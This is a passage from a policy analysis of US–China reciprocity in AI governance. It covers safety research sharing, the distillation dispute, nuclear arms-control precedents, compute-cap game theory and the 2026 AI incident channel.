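The amended agreement is narrower. It covers only basic research between government bodies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which in American policy include AI. It also strengthens the terms on openness and reciprocal access to data, and adds protections for visiting researchers. Universities and companies can still work together outside it, as most AI researchers do.

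These changes moved the agreement somewhat from diffuse towards specific reciprocity. An American agency that opens a set of weather or disease records can check whether its Chinese counterpart has opened a comparable set, and can stop sharing if it hasn't. But the governments achieved this partly by leaving out the fields in which they compete hardest, so the agreement is more useful as a model for exchanging AI research than as a way to do it. Even the cooperation it covers depends on political relations that have been getting worse. Peng (2026), in *Science in the crosshairs*, warned in July that friction between the governments may be dismantling decades of joint discovery.

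### The safety report, the Singapore Consensus and the institutes

Cooperation on AI safety has its own institutions, most of them created after Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Britain's science ministry organised it, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the writing. Bucknall and colleagues describe the interim version of May 2024 as the work of 30 countries, including the United States and China, plus the European Union and the United Nations.

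Governments that take part in the *International AI Safety Report* provide experts and comments, and all of them receive the same summary. The report reviews existing research, so nobody has to reveal a secret. A government that contributes little still gets the whole report, but its free riding does the others almost no harm. *Time* reported that China backed the second full edition, published in February 2026, and that the United States did not.

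The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference in April 2025, lists research priorities for building trustworthy AI systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, counts 88 signatories from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers. The signatories gave their time and their names, and in return got some agreement about which problems matter most. None of them committed to solving a particular problem or publishing the solution.

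The international network of AI safety institutes asks more of its members, which are government bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute. In a pilot exercise, members used testing software that Britain and Singapore had developed. Smaller members can offer the knowledge of languages and cultures that testers need to judge how a model behaves in languages other than English. The ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

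| Arrangement | What participants give | What they get | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Experts' time, comments on drafts | A common summary of the evidence | The United States, as a backer of the 2026 edition |
| Singapore Consensus | Time and a signature | Agreed research priorities | Governments, because researchers signed for themselves |
| Network of government institutes | Software, staff, language skills | Comparable tests, shared methods | China |

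In February 2025, China formed its own counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Some of its members have direct ties to the government, which gives the network's researchers influence at home. But China Focus notes that these ties may make Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent or an official opinion.

The United States and China have also each stayed out of a summit statement on AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit in 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' pledges there. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to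 set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

Unofficial meetings have been steadier. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks on AI since 2019 and produced a joint glossary of terms. Private foundations pay for these talks, so a change of president does not end them. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from both countries, met five times between October 2023 and the writing of the China Focus essay.

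The essay concludes that cooperation on AI governance research has intensified while official cooperation has broken down. Its evidence is mainly meetings, statements and shared vocabulary. This supports the claim for a fairly small group of safety specialists, but the falling share of joint papers suggests that most AI researchers have not followed them. Holding meetings and issuing statements also costs much less than running an expensive experiment and giving away the result.

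### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training examples. This is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such good answers. Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones, and nobody objects. The dispute between the United States and China is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

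In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but allege that the companies breached the American developers' terms of use by extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

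According to the agencies, the companies sent questions through cloud providers and through unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If one route was blocked, their software switched to another. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

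Some details of the advisory are less reliable than its main charge. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates as given cannot be right. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

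A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), supports the general picture. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways while China wanted to offset tighter limits on its access to chips. The chip controls may therefore have encouraged the practice that American officials now want to stop.

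China rejected the accusation within days. Its Foreign Ministry called the claims unfounded and a smear (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson described distillation as a common way for models to learn from one another and said American companies use it too. The spokesperson also said that China's open models are available to businesses everywhere and that some American companies have disclosed distilling a large number of them. The ministry offered to discuss the matter in the planned dialogue between the governments, but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

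American officials are in effect accusing China of free riding, and Chinese officials are replying that China has contributed too, though neither government used those terms. The reply has some merit, because Chinese laboratories have given away models that were expensive to train and that American researchers demonstrably use.

But the people harmed by distillation are mostly different from those who benefit from open-weight models. Suppose an American laboratory loses 4 points because distillation helps a competitor catch up. The competitor then releases a free model worth 6 points to American universities and small companies. The United States as a whole gains 2 points, but the laboratory has lost 4 and may lose more if its customers switch to the free model. Chinese officials can therefore correctly cite a net American gain while the laboratory correctly cites its own loss.

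In diffuse reciprocity, a return to the group counts as a return. This would be a better defence of Chinese companies that distil American models if the American laboratories had agreed to belong to such a group. They instead sell access under terms that restrict using the models to build competitors, which is a commercial exchange and not a contribution to a common practice. A Chinese company that distils their models through a transfer station is therefore taking what they have refused to give. Alibaba's managers, by contrast, chose to let everybody use Qwen, so an American company that distils it within its licence is accepting a gift.

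A Chinese laboratory may also publish its model to win users abroad, or because it cannot easily sell a closed one there. In either case, it is not reciprocating. The same is true of American companies that publish weaker models for commercial reasons.

The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them and "subtly alter" the answers that suspected distillers receive. This is retaliation against particular partners, as in specific reciprocity, and it will sometimes affect the wrong users. The warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. A university team with a deadline could do the same, get worse answers and never find out why. Safety researchers depend on querying these models in bulk, so such errors could damage work that benefits both countries.

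### Which safety research can rivals share?

Safety research itself can sometimes help China build more powerful models, which would give American officials a stronger objection to sharing it. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer, began partly as a safety technique but also made models much more useful.

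Bucknall and colleagues therefore examine four areas of safety research separately. For each, they ask whether cooperation could push forward the most advanced capabilities in general, help a rival in particular, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to cause harm. The table combines the first two risks.

| Research area | Advancing capabilities | Revealing sensitive information | Openings for harm |
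|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely in most cases | Possible, about chips and data-centre security | A partner could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Little, if the parties avoid sensitive topics | None directly, but a partner may bend standards to suit itself |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because most tools have many uses | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared compute, planted flaws |
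| Evaluations | Possible, through methods that draw out a model's full abilities | Likely for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge | Possible, if testers get special access |

Most verification research is unlikely to speed up AI development. A better way of measuring compute, for example, does not make a model more capable. The main danger is that engineers who design a meter for a rival's chips may need to know how those chips work. A partner might also hide a flaw in the design and use it later to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Joint development would also make it easier for each government to trust a device, because its own engineers would have helped to build it.

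Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft. They mostly record what the parties already know, so sharing them transfers little knowledge. The risk is political, because governments and companies have often used international standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues mention telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations promoted and benefited from, but consider such misuse the exception.

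Siddiqui and colleagues' work gives some reason to think the United States and China could agree on protocols. They compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including laws, official policies and company papers, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, before Donald Trump revoked the executive order that supplied much of the American material, so their findings may reflect the Biden administration's views more than its successor's.

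Infrastructure means the shared software and computing that safety researchers need. An international cluster of AI chips would let researchers run large safety experiments, but a partner could use the same chips to train a dangerous model. Sharing the cluster would at least make such misuse easier to notice. Simple testing software carries much less risk, and governments already publish some.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Tests for false or biased answers are much easier to share than tests of dangerous abilities. A good test of a dangerous ability has to find the most the model can do, and the methods for finding this can also improve the model. For example, researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A precise test of hacking ability would also give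 a rival a target to aim for.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two. They ranked the areas by risk and left the benefits for others to study. An area can rank as low-risk because the parties exchange little. Protocols are safe to share largely because both sides already know the contents, so neither learns much from the exchange.

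RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that it may be safer for the United States to avoid technical cooperation and concentrate on risk-management protocols or incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues also consider protocols suitable for cooperation, but unlike RAND they include verification, which is technical. The difference matters because any limit on AI development would need verification tools that both governments trust.

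### What happened with nuclear weapons

Rivals have shared safety technology before, in a field at least as sensitive as AI. In the early 1960s, the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. It asked for no Soviet invention in exchange, because a lower risk of an unauthorised Soviet launch was enough benefit.

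Jeffrey Ding studied this and later American efforts to help Russia, China and Pakistan in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He explains the results largely by the technology's complexity. Early permissive action links were simple enough for American officials to describe without revealing how American weapons worked. More advanced safety systems are closely tied to a weapon's design, and experts also have to pass on practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Ding argues that this works only if the technical communities on both sides have dealt with each other enough to build trust.

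After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together closely for years, and the United States could help Russia with much more complicated problems than it had discussed in the 1960s. American scientists had much weaker ties with their counterparts in China and Pakistan. The American government refused to share the locks with China in the 1990s, and after 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but again withheld the locks.

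American and Chinese nuclear experts did have some contact. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces it to the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear science, power and safety, and China was eager to learn. The two countries later opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing, which is now ten years old. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

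Four countries are too few to prove Ding's explanation, especially since politics varied along with expertise. Russia in the 1990s was poor, friendly and had a lot of poorly guarded nuclear material, so American leaders had unusually strong reasons to help it. Close ties between scientists may also result from good relations between governments as much as they help assistance succeed.

The cases suggest that rivals can exchange simple AI safety measures almost immediately, such as a definition of an incident or a rule about who may copy a model's parameters. More complicated help would depend on relationships that take years to build. RAND draws the same lesson from the nuclear case and argues that engagement now may make cooperation possible later. The expert dialogues may therefore be valuable for the relationships they build as well as for the statements they publish.

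However, some AI safety techniques make a model more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. A government therefore has more reason to hesitate to share such techniques than American officials had with warhead locks in the early 1960s. Private companies also own these techniques and may not want to give them away, while nuclear weapons belonged to governments.

### What readers cannot see

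A major advantage of published research as a contribution is that anyone can test it. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a method for detecting when a model is lying, American researchers can try it on their own models without having to trust the laboratory or inspect its buildings. But they cannot see any research the laboratory chose not to publish.

Suppose that an American laboratory makes 25 useful safety discoveries in a year and publishes 20 of them, while a Chinese laboratory makes 200 and also publishes 20. The two look equally generous from outside, although the American laboratory has shared 80 per cent of its discoveries and the Chinese one 10 per cent. Outsiders could also mistake a laboratory that publishes only five papers for a secretive one, when it may have made only five discoveries.

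The results that laboratories don't publish probably differ from the ones they do. A laboratory has the strongest reason to withhold a method that also makes its models more capable, or a test showing that a product already on sale is dangerous. Failures are also easy to leave out because publishing them earns a laboratory little credit, even though a rival that knew a promising safety method had failed could avoid relying on it.

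Inspectors looking for hidden chips have much the same problem, but secret research is even harder to find because it doesn't need a large building. Former employees sometimes reveal it, and a sudden improvement in a product may hint at it, but these clues come late and can be disputed.

This limits how far reciprocity can work. A government that wanted to make its own openness depend on China's could respond to how much Chinese laboratories publish, but not to the share of their findings they withhold. Third parties can likewise see when a laboratory has helped, in Nowak and Sigmund's terms, but often not when it had a chance to help and refused. A laboratory can therefore earn a good reputation by publishing a small part of its work and withhold the rest without penalty.

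Governments could make withholding easier to notice by agreeing in advance on what each laboratory will publish. If every laboratory had to release the results of a named set of safety tests for each new model, readers would notice a missing result. A laboratory could still run other tests in private.

### Does safety research need a return?

These difficulties matter less if sharing is worthwhile even when nothing is returned. An accident with an American or Chinese model could harm people in the other country. The United States therefore benefits as soon as Chinese developers adopt an American laboratory's method for making such accidents less likely, just as it benefited from safer Soviet warheads.

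Whether the benefit is large enough depends on what else the method does. Suppose that sharing a method takes staff time worth 1 point to the United States, and that safer Chinese models are worth 3 points to it. If the method does nothing for Chinese capabilities, the United States gains 2 points and needs no return. If the method also helps a Chinese laboratory catch up, and this sets the United States back 4 points, sharing leaves it 2 points worse off, so it would need something worth at least 2 points in return. This is why Bucknall and colleagues care so much about separating safety from capability.

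The calculation assumes that the recipient uses the method and otherwise behaves as before, but neither is certain. In a competitive market, few laboratories may adopt a safety method that slows their product down or makes it refuse more requests. A method that works well might make a laboratory's managers feel safe enough to release a powerful model sooner. Bucknall and colleagues mention a version of this risk, noting that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment. The giver could then face a model that is somewhat safer but much more capable or more widely used.

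A country may gain from sharing existing research even if it gets nothing in return, but someone still has to pay for new research. Suppose a project costs 5 points and is worth 4 points to each of the two countries. Neither will pay for it alone, although each would gain 1.5 points if they split the cost equally. If the project were worth 6 points to each, either country would pay for it alone if it had to, but each would rather wait for the other to pay, because the free rider would gain 6 points and the country that paid would gain only 1.

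Reciprocity matters more for the effort put into research than for the resulting papers. The United States may lose nothing when Chinese developers read an American safety paper, but it does lose if Chinese laboratories do less safety work because they can rely on American results. Withholding later papers would be a poor response because it would save little and make Chinese models more dangerous to Americans as well. A threat to withhold them is therefore hard to believe when the research protects both countries.

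## Can matched steps and open exchange be combined?

A government has little reason to withhold safety research from a rival, but it may lose its lead if it keeps to a compute cap that the rival has broken. It can therefore make sense to exchange safety research openly and limit compute through matched steps, or to start with one form of reciprocity and add the other later.

### Keohane's case for using both

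Keohane thought specific reciprocity suited the usual condition of world politics, in which states feel few obligations to each other. Unlike diffuse reciprocity, it protects them from exploitation, but governments that retaliate for every injury can end up in a feud.

He also argued that specific exchanges can help diffuse reciprocity develop. If two governments swap everything at the same moment, neither learns whether the other would return a favor later. If one gives first and gets its return months later, it has some evidence that the other can be trusted, and may accept a longer delay next time.

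Governments could combine the two forms of reciprocity in AI cooperation in several ways. One government could take small steps alone and invite a reply. Two governments could exchange information first and add limits later, or share safety research openly while keeping a strict account of compute.

### Osgood's graduated initiatives

If two players following tit-for-tat both defect in the same round, they will keep defecting forever. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way out of such a conflict in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

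Under GRIT, a government announces a small conciliatory step in advance, explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites its rival to reply in some way. It then takes the step on schedule, in a way the rival can observe, whether or not the rival has promised anything. The government keeps taking small steps for a while if the rival does not reply, and takes larger ones if it does. Throughout, it keeps its ability to defend itself and resists any attempt to exploit its restraint.

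GRIT has elements of both kinds of reciprocity. The rival may choose what to return and when, as in diffuse reciprocity, but the size of the initiator's later steps depends on the rival's conduct, as in specific reciprocity.

The compute-cap game shows why such a gamble can be worthwhile. Suppose the United States and China both exceed the cap in every round, so each gets 1 point per round. The United States then keeps to the cap for two rounds to see whether China follows. If China keeps exceeding the cap, the United States loses 1 point in each of those rounds, a total of 1.9 points when the weight on the next round (w) is 0.9. If China plays tit-for-tat, the United States loses 1 point in the first round but gains 2 in every later round, for a total gain of 17. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance that China plays tit-for-tat is above about 10 per cent (1.9/18.9). If the United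 States were prepared to wait four rounds, that chance would have to be above about 17 per cent.

A step a tenth of the size needs the same chance of success to be worth taking, but a government that has misjudged its rival loses only a tenth as much, which is the reason to start small. This assumes that the government can recover from the loss, which it might not if a brief pause let a rival take a decisive lead in AI.

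### Kennedy's initiatives in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet government stopped jamming the Voice of America. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, soon announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

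The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this sequence the "Kennedy experiment" and considered it a fair test of ideas like Osgood's. Neither side gave up much in the early steps, since the United States had recently finished a large series of tests and Soviet production of the bombers was probably near its end anyway. But the American step was easy to check, because an atmospheric explosion leaves radioactive debris that other countries can detect.

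It is hard to know how much the speech itself achieved, because the two leaders might have reached a treaty without any unilateral step. They had just come close to nuclear war, their diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China. The treaty also left both countries free to build more missiles, so the initiatives reduced tension more than they limited weapons.

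### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

President George H. W. Bush went much further on 27 September 1991. He announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union had taken nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons they signed in July 1991.

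Bush had reasons to hurry. Soviet hardliners had attempted a coup in August, and American officials worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. Negotiating inspections would have taken too long.

The initiatives included no inspections and no duty to exchange figures, so nobody ever verified the reductions. Russian officials later said that they had cut their tactical arsenal by about three-quarters, but other governments could not confirm the starting number or the number left. In 2004 an American official said Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the measures had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations.

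The United States could tolerate that uncertainty because it no longer needed most of the weapons it gave up. It also kept thousands of long-range warheads, which START covered with inspections. The 1991 initiatives therefore support taking unverified steps when a government would be safe even if its rival cheated. They offer little support for an unverified pause in training frontier models, because a rival that kept training in secret might gain a lot.

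A government applying Osgood's rules to AI would choose a step that other governments could see and that would do it little harm if they did not reciprocate. For example, it could publish a list of its largest data centres or open one model to foreign testers.

### How the public judges a reply

Governments that make the first move also risk looking foolish at home. Political scientists tested this in April and May 2023 with parallel survey experiments on 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese. They asked people to imagine a trade war in 2025 in which one country removes its tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other country then removes its tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or removes none. Each person saw one version and said whether they approved of how their own country handled it.

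| Goods freed from tariffs in reply | Americans, United States moved first | Chinese, China moved first | Americans, United States replied | Chinese, China replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 77% | 76% | 67% | 79% |
| $100 billion | 79% | 76% | 72% | 77% |
| $50 billion | 63% | 67% | 69% | 84% |
| None | 60% | 63% | 45% | 70% |

The results are fairly encouraging for a government considering a first step. Even when the other country gave nothing back, 60 per cent of Americans and 63 per cent of Chinese approved of their own country's handling. Americans also disliked their country ignoring a Chinese concession, the only case in which a majority did not approve. In the equivalent case, approval among Chinese respondents fell from 77 to 70 per cent, but this drop could easily have been due to chance.

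When a country answered the first move with a step half as large, people in the country that had moved first approved of it hardly more than of no reply at all, but people in the replying country were content with it. A government could therefore send a reply that satisfies its own public but leaves the other country's public feeling cheated.

The researchers found that the preference for reciprocating came mainly from people who did not consider their country superior to others. Nationalists approved of their country's policy almost whatever it was, so a leader who depends on nationalist voters has less to gain from reciprocating.

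These answers concerned an imaginary trade war, in which people could easily compare the tariff cuts. They would find it much harder to judge whether an American chip licence matched a Chinese safety test. A government might then have to persuade its public that the reply was fair, and its opponents could just as plausibly argue that it was not.

### Exchanging information first

Two governments could also begin by exchanging information, which doesn't require either to stop doing anything. Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and give regular updates on what their AI systems can do. This would help each side judge whether the other was close to building something dangerous, and would give officials practice working together before they had to agree on inspections.

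Arms control followed a similar order. The first treaty limiting long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other outside observation. Under START, signed in 1991, the two sides exchanged detailed figures and let inspectors check them. Barnett cites START as evidence that rivals can accept invasive monitoring despite deep mistrust.

Barnett does not set out a full sequence for AI. The next table shows one that the two governments could follow, ending with a limit on training.

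| Step | How the other side could check | What a government could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| List of large data centres | Satellite images, public records | Little, since most are already known |
| Number of chips at each site | Sales records, visits | A hidden reserve of compute |
| Updates on capabilities | Joint tests of some models | A concealed lead |
| Limit on training | Inspections, power meters | Possibly a decisive lead |

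Lists and chip counts suit a matched exchange. Both governments could hand over their lists on the same day, and either could refuse to go further if it found a serious omission in the other's list. Capability updates are harder to match because the leading country has more to reveal, and it may not want its rival to know how large its lead is.

The early steps test honesty only where lying brings little benefit. A government that planned to hide a training run later would still submit an accurate list of buildings that satellites can see. Honesty in these steps is therefore weak evidence of how a government will behave later, although a lie would be a useful warning.

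An exchange of information can also encourage the behaviour that a later limit is meant to prevent. Barnett notes that states expecting a ban might stockpile compute beforehand. If the exchange is presented as a step towards a limit, each government has a reason to hide some chips before submitting its first list. News that a rival is close to an important advance could also make a government speed up.

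The governments could not take as long to complete the sequence as arms controllers did. The 19 years between 1972 and 1991 did relatively little harm to verification, because inspectors could still count missiles at the end. In AI, a limit that takes effect after somebody has trained a dangerous model may be too late. Barnett explains that the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

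Barnett also points out that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early. This is a good reason to exchange lists of data centres now, while governments give up little by doing so. It is a weaker reason to set a limit immediately, because the same uncertainty prevents governments from knowing how much they would gain by stopping at a particular level.

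### Open safety research and a strict compute account

In a third arrangement, the two countries would use both forms from the start. Each would publish safety research for anyone to use, regardless of how much the other published, but would keep to its compute limit only if inspectors confirmed that the other was doing the same.

The arrangement uses open exchange where a government can safely give more than it receives, and matched steps where it can't. If China publishes less safety research than the United States, the United States loses some useful results, but if China secretly trains a much larger model, the United States may lose its lead. The safety research could also strengthen the limit. In Gan's model, a pause in AI development lasted longer when both countries carried out the same verified safety work.

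One practical problem with the division would be deciding what counts as safety research, since laboratories sometimes use the same methods to improve capabilities. The governments could start with the lower-risk areas that Bucknall and colleagues identified, such as protocols, and consider other methods one at a time.

The other problem is that safety experiments use compute. If the agreement exempted them, a company could call a prohibited training run a safety experiment. Suppose each country may use 15 units of compute, plus up to 3 exempt units for safety work. Inspectors would have to check the purpose of a sixth of all permitted computing, which would mean reading the code and data that laboratories most want to protect. Counting every experiment and letting each country choose how much of its 15 units to spend on safety would be simpler, but laboratories under pressure might then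 cut safety work first.

### The AI dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have begun to treat AI safety separately from chip controls, though neither has described this as combining specific and diffuse reciprocity. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The last official talks had been in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

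According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the earlier talks as one of several pillars of the wider relationship, much like past climate talks, while American officials treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Quartz (2026) reported that by July 2026 China wanted technical rather than political talks but had not decided which officials to send.

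The first new round took place in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Chinese state media said only that the two sides had discussed AI issues. China's Commerce Ministry later said this first dialogue was part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

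Two days before the talks, CNN reported a case in which such a channel might have helped. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, recounts that American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Neither government has connected this incident to the channel, and Wang infers a link only from the dates.

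At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on 26 September, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". The Chinese version referred to AI and said "in November". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still used the old one. The different names probably matter little by themselves, but they could cause trouble if officials later disagreed about which systems the channel covers.

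The announcement of the channel left out most of what officials would need to use it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a Chinese explanation in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The account listed issues they would have to settle, including how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what would happen if a government failed to do so. It also called for more countries to have a say.

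### What American officials have ruled out

American officials have been clear that the talks will not limit AI development. At the September summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, supported dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

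Bessent was more positive about practical cooperation. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. But he also said the countries should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

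Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards they thought "at least minimum guardrails" on AI would be good, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. Bessent then announced the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said competition would not affect this agreement, and that American laboratories still needed to stay ahead.

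| Subject | What officials announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | First round in September, next in November | Who takes part, how often |
| Incident channel | Agreement to create one | What counts as an incident, how quickly to report it, who answers |
| Testing practices | American expectation of an exchange | Which tests, and in how much detail |
| Military decisions | Human involvement, by the American account | What counts as a major decision, how to check |
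| "Minimum guardrails" | Shared interest, by Trump's account | What they are |

No item in the table requires either country to use less compute or delay a model. So far the two governments have mainly agreed to talk and to warn each other about some events they have not defined.

### Has anyone staffed the channel?

On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, was still proposing subjects for the next dialogue, such as what developers must do before they release a system. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen. Officials may also have met privately, but by 5 December neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November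 session or named anyone to run the channel.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the original hotline on 20 June 1963 and had it working by 30 August, ten weeks later. Their agreement specified the route of the cables and how many teleprinters each side would supply to the other. In early December 2026, ten weeks after the AI agreement, no comparable detail was public.

Finding the right people may be harder this time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, those who know most about testing AI models often lack political authority, while those with authority lack the technical knowledge. The Treasury, for example, has led the American side in the trade talks but does not specialise in evaluating frontier models. A warning at night might need both an engineer to understand it and a senior official to act on it.

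Undefined terms also make reciprocity difficult. If the channel stays silent for a year, the United States will not know whether China had no serious incidents, had some but did not consider them reportable, or concealed them, so it could not sensibly respond by withholding its own reports. The two governments could begin with a short list of events that both would report and with routine test messages, which operators of the original hotline sent every hour, to show at least that someone was answering.

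### Can a quarrel over chips stop the safety talks?

Anyone combining the two forms must decide whether to link them. If the United States breaks a bargain over chips, China could retaliate by suspending the safety talks. An unrelated dispute would then stop the research and warnings that protect both countries.

China has linked issues in this way before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Both times, China stopped talks on a danger it shared with the United States. If Chinese officials still regard AI talks as a pillar of the wider relationship, a dispute over another issue could easily interrupt them.

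Events in autumn 2026 are more reassuring. American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation 12 days before the first AI dialogue, and China took part anyway. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, but the leaders still discussed AI. Wang reports that Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, had said chip controls were not on the agenda in September. This suggests that both governments wanted to keep AI talks somewhat separate from these disputes, though a few months without a suspension of talks prove little. China also had other reasons to attend the summit, including the trade truce.

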